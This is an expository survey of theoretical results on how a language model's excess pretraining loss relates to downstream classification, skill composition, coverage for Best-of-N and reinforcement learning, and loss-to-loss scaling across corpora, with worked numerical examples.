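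The bound of Saunshi and colleagues measures this fragility through B, the largest weight the classifier needs. A classifier that computes the probability of "pleased" minus that of "displeased" directly from the word probabilities needs weights of 1.8 for "good" and −2.2 for "bad" in the first example, and 101 and −99 in the second. When the corpus consists entirely of texts like those in the task, the loss-dependent part of the bound falls to 0.1 at an excess loss of about 0.001 nats in the first example and about 0.0000005 nats in the second.

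Learning such a faint signal also barely lowers the pretraining loss. In the second example, a model that gives "good" a probability of 0.495 regardless of mood has an excess loss of only about 0.00005 nats. Each word also carries so little evidence about the mood that identifying it with near certainty would take roughly 20,000 words, all written in the same mood. Even then, the accumulated evidence would reach the classifier only through the probabilities of a single word.

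### Excluding irrelevant states with a prompt

Many tasks depend on only a few of the hidden states, which let Wei and colleagues weaken their condition. Their method is prompt tuning, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a few vectors placed before the text, along with a classifier on the model's output.

In this analysis, the model represents each word by its row of W, which lists the word's probability in each state. A trained vector placed in front of the text acts like an invented word that only certain states could emit, so it rules out the other states at that position. It also rules out, at the next position, any state that can follow only the excluded ones. The word probabilities there then mix fewer columns of W, and only those columns have to be linearly independent.

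With the same three moods, a task might ask whether the writer is more than four times as likely to be pleased as displeased. One text gives probabilities of 0.6 for pleased, 0.1 for displeased and 0.3 for neutral, so the answer is yes. Another gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the answer is no. The probability of "good" is 0.675 in both cases, so a classifier that uses only the word probabilities must get one of them wrong. If a prompt excludes the neutral mood and favours neither of the others, the probabilities of pleased and displeased become 0.86 and 0.14 for the first text and stay at 0.75 and 0.25 for the second. The probability of "good" is then 0.73 for the first text and 0.675 for the second, and a threshold of 0.70 separates them.

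The method requires the states the task depends on to belong to a set that consists of exactly the states reachable in one step from some group of starting states. If any state can follow any other, an invented word at the front excludes no states at the next position. The proof also assumes that the model handles an invented vector exactly as correct inference in the hidden Markov model would. Pretraining loss offers no evidence for this, because pretraining uses only real words.

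### Adding a memory

In a hidden Markov model, the influence of an early state fades as the text goes on, but the subject of an article or the opinion in a review usually lasts much longer. Wei and colleagues therefore added a memory, a set of cells whose contents stay fixed throughout the text. At each position, the hidden state selects one cell and a grammatical role, and the word probabilities depend on the state, the role and the cell's contents. In their example sentence, "The cow in the pasture rolled on the grass happily", one cell holds the subject, another the location and a third the sentiment. A downstream task concerns the contents of a single cell.

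The classifier can now give more weight to some positions than others. A position that calls for a noun naming the location carries a lot of information about the location, while one that calls for an article such as "the" carries almost none. The columns of W therefore need to be linearly independent only for the informative roles, as long as the word probabilities for those roles can be distinguished from those for the other roles. The classifier is an attention head, which finds the informative positions and averages the information there. It also takes the words themselves as input, because the model's prediction for a position does not depend on the word there.

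The guarantee applies to texts in which at least one position certainly has an informative role for the right cell. Wei and colleagues consider this realistic because the grammar of a complete sentence usually leaves little doubt about each word's role. Prompt tuning weakens the condition further by excluding cell contents that don't matter for the task.

### Tests on synthetic text

To test whether the results hold when prediction is imperfect, Wei and colleagues generated text from random hidden Markov models with a vocabulary of 10 symbols and between 4 and 30 hidden states. They trained a six-layer model similar to BERT, Google's masked-prediction model, on 5,000 sequences of 10,240 symbols. They derived the downstream labels from the exact state probabilities, which can be calculated for synthetic text, and trained the classifiers on 5,000 labelled examples.

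Prompt tuning with 20 trained vectors beat a linear classifier alone at every number of states, averaged over 20 repetitions. The advantage was largest with more than 10 states, where the linear classifier has no guarantee. Prompt tuning also helped with 4, 8 and 10 states, where a linear classifier on a perfect model should be enough. The gain there must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as errors in the model's probabilities, nearly dependent columns or the limited number of labels.

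The experiment on the memory variant used four hidden states and a single cell with 2, 3, 5 or 7 possible contents, which makes 8 to 28 combinations of state and content for 10 symbols to distinguish. The attention classifier reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy in all four settings, well above the linear classifier on ordinary hidden Markov text. This comparison changes both the text and the classifier. The memory task is also easier because every symbol can carry evidence about the cell, whereas evidence about the first hidden state fades with distance.

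These tests support the conditions on the text, but none of them varied the pretraining loss while holding the text fixed, so they don't measure how fast recovery improves as the loss falls.

### Class diversity

*Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (Zhao, Chen and Du, 2023) allows for imperfect prediction. Its hidden variable is a vector. Zhao, Chen and Du assume that every text x has an ideal representation h(x), made up of r numbers, and that the true probabilities of the masked word and of the downstream label are both softmax functions of linear scores computed from h(x). Pretraining and the downstream task therefore differ only in the last linear layer.

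The analysis treats masked prediction as a classification problem with one class per word, about 30,000 for BERT. Pretraining helps a downstream task only if errors in the representation that would harm the task also raise the pretraining loss. Whether they do depends on the last layer, a matrix α that contains a vector of r numbers for each word.

Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for opinion and one for length, and the word vectors are (1, 0) for "good", (−1, 0) for "bad", (0, 0.1) for "long" and (0, −0.1) for "short". If a model gets the opinion number wrong by 0.5, the scores of "good" and "bad" are each off by 0.5, which raises the loss noticeably. If it gets the length number wrong by 0.5, the scores of "long" and "short" are each off by only 0.05. For small errors, the excess loss is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared score errors, which is 0.5 in the first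 case and 0.005 in the second. But a downstream task that depends on length is still affected by the full error of 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues measure diversity by the smallest eigenvalue of ααᵀ, which they write ν̃. It is the square of the last layer's least singular value, and it shows how strongly the word scores respond to the direction of the representation that affects them least. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.02, so ν̃ = 0.02. The squared error in length is 0.25, which is exactly the squared score error of 0.005 divided by 0.02. Their central lemma has the same form:

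downstream excess loss ≤ constant × (pretraining excess loss)/ν̃.

The downstream bound here falls in proportion to the pretraining excess loss, while the bound of Saunshi and colleagues falls only with its square root. The improvement comes from assuming that both tasks have softmax probabilities and use cross-entropy, so that both losses grow with the square of small score errors.

The lemma implies that, with n pretraining examples, the downstream excess loss falls as 1/(ν̃√n), compared with 1/√m for training from scratch on m labelled examples. Film-review classification has about 67,000 labelled examples, while a pretraining corpus can supply more than 100 million masked words. If ν̃ were 1 and nothing else differed, pretraining would make the rate about 39 times smaller.

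That rate omits a term for learning the task's own last layer, which still falls only as 1/√m. When the ideal representation is a linear projection of d input features down to r numbers, and the words are as diverse as possible, the bound is of order √(dr²/n) + √(r/m) with pretraining and √(d/m) without it. With d = 10,000, r = 10, and n and m as above, the bound is about 0.11 with pretraining and 0.39 without, ignoring constants and logarithms. With r = 100, the first term alone is 1, so the bound no longer shows any benefit from pretraining.

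The result is weaker for real models for two reasons. First, the lemma's constant includes one factor that is at most half the probability of the least likely word and another that shrinks exponentially as the scores grow. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, these factors make the bound far looser than its rate suggests. Second, ν̃ depends only on the last layer, so it cannot measure whether the task's texts resemble the pretraining corpus. Using ν̃ in place of the general measure of diversity assumes that they do.

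Zhao and colleagues also tried to raise the diversity directly by adding a term to BERT's pretraining loss that rewards a large determinant of ααᵀ. They then fine-tuned the models on eight standard language tasks, with five runs each. At the strongest setting, the average score rose on six of the eight tasks, but only two scores changed by a point or more. The score for recognising paraphrases rose from 86.1 to 89.4, and the score for deciding whether one sentence follows from another rose from 63.6 to 67.9. Both tasks have fewer than 4,000 training examples, and the ordinary model's results on them varied widely. On the paraphrase task, one of the ordinary model's five runs had an accuracy of 71 per cent while the other four had 86 or 87, and this one run accounts for much of the difference.

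### What word embeddings reveal about contexts

Wang starts from the distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. This approach assumes less about how the text arises, with no hidden process and no ideal representation that pretraining and the task share. Wang first shows that accurate word prediction makes the distances between word embeddings reflect how similar the words' contexts are.

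To compare two words, Wang uses the Hellinger distance H between their context distributions. If P(x) is the probability of context x given that the first word fills the gap, and Q(x) the same for the second, then

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all contexts. The distance is 0 for words with identical contexts and 1 for words that never share one.

The model learns to predict a word from its context, and this distance concerns the context given the word. Bayes' rule connects the two. Using it, one can split the excess loss into two parts that are never negative. One part measures errors in how often the model expects each word overall. The other is the average, over words, of the KL divergence between the word's true context distribution and the one implied by the model, with each word weighted by its frequency p(v). A small excess loss therefore forces the implied contexts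 of every common word to be nearly right. With a softmax, the Hellinger distance between two implied context distributions depends on the embeddings in a simple way, and for embeddings a distance d apart the result is

√(1 − exp(−c₁d²)) − √(ε/p) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−c₂d²)) + √(ε/p).

Here p is the frequency of the rarer word, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the model. If the excess loss ε were zero, two words would have the same embedding exactly when they had the same contexts.

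The error term √(ε/p) is large for ordinary words. For a word that makes up one token in a thousand, the excess loss ε has to be about 0.00001 nats to bring the term down to 0.1. At an excess loss of 0.4 nats, the term is 0.89 even for a word that makes up half of all text, which is close to 1, the largest value H can take.

A small simulation suggests that the geometry appears at a much higher loss than the bound requires. Wang built an artificial language of 48 words in 16 groups of three synonyms, with the next word depending on the previous three, and trained small models on 500,000 examples. Across the 120 pairs of groups, embedding distance and contextual distance had a rank correlation of 0.79. At the best architecture's excess loss of about 0.074 nats, the error term for a word of average frequency is about 1.9, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The correlation also improved as the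 loss fell during training, which is consistent with the theory. Wang leaves for future work whether the same holds for a large model and natural text.

### Four sources of error in a linear probe

The same framework gives a bound for linear probes that label a position in a text, for example by deciding whether "Jordan" in "traveled to Jordan" is a place or a person. The probe's only input is the representation of the context, so it has to rely on which words could fill the position, and many of these would be place names such as "Qatar". As in the bound of Saunshi and colleagues, each word counts as evidence for a class, and the probe picks the class whose words are most probable.

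Wang bounds how much more often the probe errs than the best possible classifier on the same contexts. The bound grows with the sum of four terms, three of them approximation errors that remain however many labels there are:

- **Prediction error**, 2ε/ρ, where ρ is the least total evidence that any context provides. With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this is 0.2.
- **Linearisation error**, which is small when the words that favour the same class have embeddings close together, so that a single direction can stand for all of them.
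- **Compatibility error**, which measures how far the evidence from plausible words disagrees with the true label probabilities.
- **Estimation error**, which comes from fitting the probe to m labelled examples and falls as 1/m.

The compatibility error makes the assumed link between text and task most explicit. Wei and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues, assume a perfect link through a hidden state or a common representation. This bound allows an imperfect link and counts the resulting error as a separate term. That term does not contain ε, so lowering the pretraining loss cannot reduce it. If the label depends on something that the plausible words at that position don't reflect, the probe has this error even when the model's loss is at the entropy floor.

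The bound then raises the sum to a power between one half and one. The exponent is close to one half when many contexts are nearly tied between two classes, which gives the same square root as in Saunshi and colleagues' bound. It approaches one when near-ties are rare. Near-ties matter because a small error in the probabilities can change the predicted class of an ambiguous review but not of a clear one.

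The linearisation argument holds only if ε is smaller than the frequency of the rarest word. In a realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that frequency is at most 0.00002, so the theorem applies only to models whose loss is within 0.00002 nats of the floor. The models in the simulation were much further from the floor, but extra labels still reduced the probe's error, as expected. In the artificial language, Wang could compute exactly the best representation for the model's own output layer, and this representation generally gave the most accurate probe.

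### Text generation

For text generation, which is also a downstream task, excess loss limits how much probability a model can put on implausible words. Wang supposes that only some words are plausible after each passage. If a model gives them a total probability of s, its KL divergence from the truth is at least log(1/s), so s is at least 1 minus the divergence. A model with an excess loss of 0.05 nats therefore puts on average at least 95 per cent of its probability on plausible words. This guarantee doesn't require an excess loss near zero, because the model only has to avoid implausible words and needn't get the probabilities of the plausible ones right.

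The average is taken over passages from the corpus, but a model generating text continues its own output, which may drift towards passages that are rare in the corpus. Wang accounts for this with a constant C, the largest factor by which any passage is more common in generated text than in the corpus. C has the same role as 1/γ in the bound of Saunshi and colleagues, and the guarantee becomes 1 − Cε.

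Pretraining also narrows the search in later training. Wang considers a simplified form of post-training that raises the expected reward of each word while a penalty of strength λ keeps the model close to a reference distribution. With a uniform reference over a vocabulary of d words, the worst-case shortfall from the best reward is of order λ log d, plus the error in the reward estimates. With the pretrained model as the reference, log d becomes log k, where k is the largest number of plausible next words after any passage. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and k = 50, the logarithm drops from 10.8 to 3.9.

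The improvement requires more accurate pretraining because it adds a term of 4Ck²ε. With k = 50 and C = 1, this term stays below 0.1 only if ε is below 0.00001 nats. The analysis also idealises language by assuming that every plausible word has a probability of at least 1/k and every other word has a probability of zero. In the artificial language, where 18 of the 48 words are plausible after any passage, starting from the pretrained model substantially reduced the shortfall at all three penalty strengths that Wang tried. Models with lower pretraining loss also had a smaller shortfall.

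## From excess loss to skills and to later training

Each bound so far covers a narrow kind of task, such as classification or choosing the next word. Arora and Goyal argue more broadly that as excess loss falls, a model gets better at language skills in general and at combinations of them, even if nobody has listed the skills. They take the observed relation between scale and loss as given and do not analyse training.

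### Why ten times the scale halves the excess

The relation they use is a law fitted to the Chinchilla models, which gives the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens as

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The constant 1.61 is the entropy floor, if we assume that ever larger models trained on ever more data would learn the distribution of text perfectly. The other two terms are the excess loss. Using ten times as many weights divides the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and using ten times as much data divides the third by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. A model with 10 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens has a predicted loss of 2.11, of which 0.50 is excess. With ten times as much of both, the predicted loss falls by 12 per cent to 1.86, and the excess falls by half to 0.25.

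If the true floor were 1.4 instead of the fitted 1.61, the same step would remove only about a third of the excess.

### From excess loss to questions about a text

Ambiguous pronouns like the one in the sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators are common, so Arora and Goyal expect a model that cannot resolve them to show excess loss at many places in the surrounding text. Reducing that excess loss should then make such misunderstandings rarer.

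But ordinary text does not come with questions like "Who feared violence?". The theory therefore supposes that some unspecified process adds multiple-choice questions, called cloze questions, to each piece of text at test time. The cloze sufficiency assumption is that a model's average loss on these questions is within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess loss on ordinary text.

Theorem 3 gives this some support. Suppose that the excess loss at one position in a text is ε, and that the possible next words are split into two lists, one with the words that human writers use there more often than the model predicts and the other with all the rest. The task is to say which list contains the next word. By Pinsker's inequality, the model's probability for the first list differs from the human probability by at most √(2ε), which Arora and Goyal interpret as the chance of a wrong answer. For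 ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.2.

This result is much weaker than the assumption. The question is about the next word rather than the meaning of the passage, and Arora and Goyal concede that it is fairly artificial. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, which falls with the square root of ε, while the assumption requires the two losses to rise and fall in proportion.

### Skills as a random graph

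Arora and Goyal next distribute the mistakes across skills. They draw a bipartite graph, in which skills form one group of nodes, pieces of text form the other, and lines run only between the groups. Each text is between a paragraph and a few pages long. A line joins a skill to a text if answering the text's questions requires the skill. For example, the sentence about the councilmen requires pronoun resolution, an understanding of "because", and some knowledge of permits and demonstrations. In the simplest version, every text requires k skills, drawn independently at random before the text is produced.

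A model's competence on a skill is 1 minus its error rate on the questions in randomly chosen texts that require the skill. Competence on a pair of skills is measured the same way, on texts that require both. A mistake counts against every skill the text requires, even if only one caused it, so the measure tends to understate what the model can do.

A model that makes mistakes on 5 per cent of texts does not necessarily have an error rate of about 5 per cent on each skill, because the mistakes might all fall on texts that require pronoun resolution. Nobody knows where they fall, so the theorem has to hold for every possible choice of 5 per cent of the texts. It can because the lines between texts and skills are random. For any one choice, the probability that the lines from those texts bunch together on a small group of skills is so low that it stays low even when added up over the huge number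 of possible choices.

Let θ be the share of texts with a mistake, α the share of skills for which the theorem promises nothing, and β the factor by which the error on the remaining skills may exceed θ. With H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x), the condition is

H(θ) + kθ [H(βα) − βα log(1/α) − (1 − βα) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0.

The first term counts the possible sets of texts. The second measures how unlikely it is that a fraction βα of the lines from such a set end at a fraction α of the skills. If the sum is negative, at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have an error of at most βθ.

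Suppose each text requires eight skills, the model makes mistakes on 5 per cent of texts, and α = 0.2. With logarithms to base 2, H(0.05) is 0.2864 and kθ is 0.4. For β = 3.3, the bracket is −0.7171, so the sum is 0.2864 − 0.2868, just below zero. At least 80 per cent of skills therefore have an error of at most 3.3 × 0.05, or 16.5 per cent.

### Combinations of skills

For pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal halve the loss and glue the texts together two by two. If a model makes mistakes on 2.5 per cent of texts, at most 5 per cent of the glued texts contain one. Each glued text requires 16 skills, which we can regard as eight random pairs. The numbers in the condition are now the same as before, so at least 80 per cent of pairs have an error of at most 16.5 per cent. Gluing texts in fours gives the result for groups of four. The condition yields these limits on the error for 80 per cent of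 skills, pairs or groups:

| Texts with a mistake | Single skills | Pairs | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.5% | 31% | 56% |
| 2.5% | 8.8% | 16.5% | 31% |
| 1.25% | 4.7% | 8.8% | 16.5% |

Each time the loss halves, pairs of skills reach the limit that single skills had before, and groups of four reach the limit that pairs had. According to the fitted law, halving the loss takes about ten times the scale. In this sense, competence on combinations rises almost as fast as competence on single skills.

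With 10,000 skills there are about 10^16 groups of four, far more than a corpus of 10^13 tokens could contain. A model that is competent on most of them must therefore handle combinations that were not in its training data. The theory does not explain how models do this. It takes the ability to generalise from the fitted law, which describes the loss on new text.

If we take the assumption literally, the figures in the table also apply only to models well beyond current scales. A text counts as a mistake if the model's loss on its questions is at least half a nat, so θ can be up to twice the average loss on the questions. The model with an excess of 0.25 then has θ = 0.5, and with eight skills per text the condition puts no limit on the error for 80 per cent of skills. With 16 skills per text, it limits their error to about 95 per cent. To reach θ = 0.05, the model would need roughly 2,600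 times as many weights and tokens under the fitted law. The theory is better understood as an account of how competence grows than as a guarantee for any existing model.

### Testing the argument

The random graph only distributes mistakes among skills. The link from lower loss to fewer mistakes, which the theory was meant to explain, comes from the cloze sufficiency assumption. A model could reduce its excess loss by predicting names, dates or spelling better, without understanding any more of what it reads. The theory assumes, but does not show, that this does not happen.

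The process that writes the questions may also tailor them to each model. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but two models may then face different questions, so their competence is not comparable. Arora and Goyal note that two models with equal loss can differ somewhat on language tasks, and the assumption allows such differences only within its small factor. The assumption is also hard to test, because measuring the excess loss requires knowing the entropy floor.

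Some skills also don't fit the question format. Arora and Goyal point out that a multiple-choice question about irony reveals the irony it is meant to test. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which builds on their framework, lists the use of such questions to test skills among its key assumptions.

Later theoretical work has mostly changed the graph of skills and texts. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), skills form levels, and a model can acquire an advanced skill only after certain simpler ones. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) also allows for prerequisites, and analyses simple learners on random graphs, which acquire many skills once they pass a threshold. If skills depend on one another, texts no longer combine them independently, and mistakes could cluster much more than the condition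 allows.

Real text also falls into fields such as news, mathematics and code. The overall loss can drop because a model improves on everyday prose, even if it makes no progress in mathematics. The theory cannot predict the rate of improvement within each field.

Experiments on combining skills are less encouraging than the theory. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave openly available models linguistic and logical tasks that combined skills demonstrated in the prompt. Examples of the simple tasks could worsen performance on the combined task. The models struggled to recognise which skills to use and to put them together, even when the examples spelled out the reasoning. Arora and Goyal's guarantee covers only texts drawn from the same distribution as the corpus, where the combinations arise naturally, so these results do not refute it. They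 do suggest that the guarantee is of little use for predicting performance on unfamiliar tasks that a user assembles in a prompt.

### Coverage of good responses

Choosing the right option is also different from producing a good answer, which is what later training depends on. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while one that solves it 5 per cent of the time has a 56 per cent chance. The same arithmetic applies to Best-of-N, which draws N responses from a finished model and keeps the best.

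Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore ask how often a model gives good responses far too little probability. Let π(y|x) be the true probability of a whole response y to a prompt x in the training data, and q(y|x) the model's probability. The coverage profile at level N is

Cov_N = the probability, over prompts and true responses, that π(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N.

Smaller values are better. Cov_20 = 0.1 means that a tenth of the responses in the data are at least 20 times less likely under the model than under the data distribution.

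The excess loss on whole responses is the average of log(π/q), while the coverage profile measures only the upper tail of π/q, so the two can rank models differently. Suppose 90 per cent of solutions in the data use method A and 10 per cent use method B. Model 1 gives each method a probability of 0.5, and model 2 gives A 0.995 and B 0.005. Model 2 has the lower excess loss, 0.21 nats against 0.37, but its Cov_20 is 0.1, while model 1's is 0. On a task where only method B works, the probability of at least one success in eight attempts is 0.996 for model 1 and 0.04 for model 2.

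### How far a low loss secures coverage

A low enough excess loss does force good coverage. For N above e, Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ (excess loss on whole responses) / log(N/e).

For the confident model at N = 20, the bound is 0.209/1.996, or 0.105, very close to the true value of 0.1. But the excess adds up over the tokens of a response, so 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. The bound on Cov_N then falls to 0.1 only when N is about 10^22, which is far too many responses to draw.

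Their main theorem avoids this by analysing the training procedure instead of the loss it reaches. Take n independent training examples and the model in some class that fits them best. For N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

Cov_N ≤ (1/log N) · min over a of [log M(a)/n + a] + [log M(c log N) + log(1/δ)]/n.

Here c is a constant, and M(a) is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within a in the log-probability of any response. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second covers responses too rare for the model to learn from the data, and needs only a coarse count of models. Neither term includes the response length, although longer responses can increase M.

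This is because poor coverage raises the training loss. If a model makes the probability of a tenth of all responses at least N times too low, about a tenth of the training examples will be of that kind, and each adds at least log N to the model's loss compared with the true distribution. The model can make up only a limited amount on the other examples, so with enough data it cannot be the best fit. The argument does not depend on how much more than N times too low the probabilities are. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a rare event that does not occur in the training data. The best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero, which makes the excess loss infinite, but the coverage profile rises only by the event's small probability.

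This helps explain why pretraining prepares a model for later training even when the model's loss on whole responses is large. It does not justify choosing between two models by loss, because the theorem concerns the best fit within one class.

### From coverage to a task

Coverage of the training data helps with a task only if the data contain good responses to it. Suppose that the data give a correct response 10 per cent of the time and that Cov_(N/10) is 0.01. With a number of attempts of order N, the model's shortfall on the task after Best-of-N is then about ten times as large, or 0.1. More exactly, let T be a distribution of good responses to the task, and let Cov_M be the model's coverage profile for T at level M. If Cov_M is at most one half, 2M log(1/ε) attempts bring the expected reward within Cov_M + ε of the reward from T. For M = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 60 attempts.

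Conversely, for any model there is some reward on which N attempts fall short by at least half of Cov_(2N). This is a worst case, and a particular task may not need the responses to which the model gives too little probability.

The theorem also rests on idealised conditions. The model class must contain the true distribution, and training must find the best fit. The data must consist of separate prompts and responses, which is closer to fine-tuning than to pretraining on running text, and prompts must have the same distribution in both stages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of these simplifications. They also say that Best-of-N needs coverage, but that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear.

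### Experiments on coverage

To test whether coverage can worsen in practice while loss falls, Chen and colleagues trained small models to find paths through graphs. They fine-tuned one on a 90 to 10 mix of two kinds of graph, which had different rules for choosing a path and which the model could not distinguish. Its excess loss fell throughout. Its coverage improved at first, then worsened as the model came to fit the common kind better and the rarer kind worse. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was therefore not the best for Best-of-N with large N. A tournament picked better checkpoints by comparing how badly each one underweighted responses relative to the others.

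On natural text the true probabilities are unknown, so researchers instead use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats pass@k as one measure of how well a model supports full solutions, not as the support itself.

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of fine-tuning on OLMo-3 7B, an openly available model with 7 billion weights. It skips the examples on which the loss has already fallen most, so that training concentrates on responses to which the model still assigns low probability. In a path-finding task, ordinary fine-tuning reached the lowest loss and the best accuracy on a single attempt, but the filtered versions did much better with eight attempts. On mathematics and code, filtering raised pass@16, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, in 15 of 18 combinations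 of training data and benchmark, while single-attempt results were mixed. The largest gain was from 24 to 41 per cent, on predicting the output of programs. After reinforcement learning, the filtered models had higher single-attempt accuracy than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones in all five comparisons.

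## Which text the loss is averaged over

Pretraining loss weights every token of the held-out text equally, so each kind of text affects the average in proportion to its share of the tokens, regardless of how much it matters for a particular task. Malladi and colleagues, by contrast, improved their models by choosing which training examples should count.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a corpus resembles the text of some task, such as questions about medicines. Model A has an excess loss of 0.020 nats on every kind of text. Model B has an excess of 0.50 nats on the task's text and about 0.010 on everything else, so its average is 0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.010 ≈ 0.015. Model B has the lower average loss, even though its excess on the task's text is 25 times model A's, because its excess on the other 99 per cent of the corpus is about half of model A's.

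### What γ means for a real corpus

The bound of Saunshi and colleagues allows for such cases through γ, which measures how well the corpus covers the task's texts. Here γ is 0.01, so the theorem allows for an excess on the task's text up to 100 times the average, or 2.0 nats for model A and 1.5 for model B. If the classifier's weights are no larger than 2, the loss-dependent term of the bound is 4.0 for model A and 3.5 for model B. If a tester instead measures the excess on the task's own text and applies the theorem to that text alone, γ is 1, and the terms are 0.4 for model A and 2.0 for model B. The bound then correctly favours model A, because it uses the measured excess instead of the worst case.

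Nobody can calculate γ for a real corpus. It compares the probability of each whole text in the corpus with its probability in the task, and most passages of more than a few dozen words occur once in a corpus or not at all, so counting them gives no usable estimate. The share of the corpus that resembles the task is an ambiguous substitute, because a medical exam question resembles medical web pages in subject and quiz pages in form, and the two shares may be very different.

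A single strangely formatted question can push γ close to zero, so one can relax the definition by leaving out a small share δ of the task's texts, and γ then has to cover only the rest. A classifier's score changes by at most 2B on any text, where B is its largest weight, so leaving these texts out adds at most 2Bδ to the bound. With weights no larger than 2, leaving out the worst 1 per cent of texts adds at most 0.04.

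### How loss on one text relates to loss on another

The example assumes that two models can spread their errors over the corpus in very different ways. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how much real models differ in this way. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, given the questions, so their downstream measure is a loss and not an accuracy.

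Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained two kinds of model from scratch. Llama is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text by updating a running summary of it. The main versions had 417 and 420 million weights. They pretrained each model on one of three collections: FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational content), C4 (a cleaned general crawl of the web), or Pile UC (a mixed collection, the Pile, without its copyrighted parts). They added models that other groups had published, and collected 200 to 800 checkpoints for each configuration. They measured losses on five general corpora and nine benchmarks.

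Within each configuration, the checkpoints lay close to a curve of the form

L_y = E_y + K (L_x − E_x)^κ,

where L_x is the loss on general text and L_y the loss on a benchmark. K and κ are fitted constants, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus could reach on the two texts. On logarithmic axes, L_y − E_y plotted against L_x − E_x is a straight line. The fit was worse for checkpoints from early in training, but it held even on benchmarks where a model never did better than chance.

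A model that learned its training corpus perfectly would still predict the benchmark with the corpus's probabilities, so E_y is not the benchmark's entropy floor. If the right answer to a question is certain but the corpus continues such questions with that answer only 70 per cent of the time, the model's loss on it is log(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. More training on the same corpus cannot remove this loss, but a different corpus might.

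Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one factor at a time, retrained the model and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. Changing the pretraining text moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the depth or width of the model, the length of the training passages, the learning rate or the weight decay made no visible difference. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer made little difference once they converted the losses to bits per byte. One group of published Llama models did deviate from the curve, possibly because those models use the same vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them.

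The table gives each model's losses after about 8 billion tokens of training. The last column is the mean loss on five benchmarks, including the two shown. HellaSwag tests prediction of the likely ending of an everyday scene, and MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects.

| Pretraining text | Model | Held-out text from the same source | FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag | MMLU | Five benchmarks |
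|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| Pile UC | Llama | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| Pile UC | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |

The Llama models trained on Pile UC and on C4 have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, 3.32 and 3.29, but the C4 model is better by 0.31 on HellaSwag and worse by 0.87 on MMLU. A single loss on FineWeb-Edu could not reflect both differences. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text, however, are close to each other in almost every column.

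The agreement is looser on single benchmarks than on the mean. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Llama and Mamba had equal losses on that text, but their losses on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, were 5.73 and 5.27. Benchmark loss can also change sharply with average loss. A Llama model with 365 million weights had a loss of 2.98 on FineWeb-Edu, only 0.08 higher than a larger version's, but its loss on MMLU was 3.52, against 2.24 for the larger version. In such cases, two models need very similar average losses to be expected to match on the benchmark. The models trained for the study were small by current standards.

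### Equal perplexity as a stand-in for equal ability

If the pretraining text determines the curve, models A and B could not both have been trained on the same corpus. Two models trained on the same text to the same average loss would also have about the same loss on the task's text, however small its share of the corpus, so the average would fairly summarize the loss on every part.

Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity–capability correspondence and use it to compare model designs through small training runs. A single run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. Forecasting benchmark scores from such small runs is unreliable, since Lourie's group found in earlier work that as few as 39 per cent of downstream tasks improve predictably with scale. But the pretraining loss follows smooth laws in models with as few as 4 million weights, provided that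 the researchers search thoroughly for good training settings. So they compare designs by the compute needed to reach a given loss. A design that needs less compute to reach every loss should also need less to reach every ability, including abilities that nobody can forecast.

Some researchers check in each study whether loss corresponds to benchmark accuracy. In one study, they compared transformers that rescale the numbers passing through them before each processing step (pre-norm) with transformers that do so after it (post-norm). They trained models of 4, 34 and 134 million weights with each design and plotted benchmark accuracy against loss. On several benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, both designs followed the same trend, which justified comparing them by loss alone. Pre-norm had lower loss over the range of sizes they tested.

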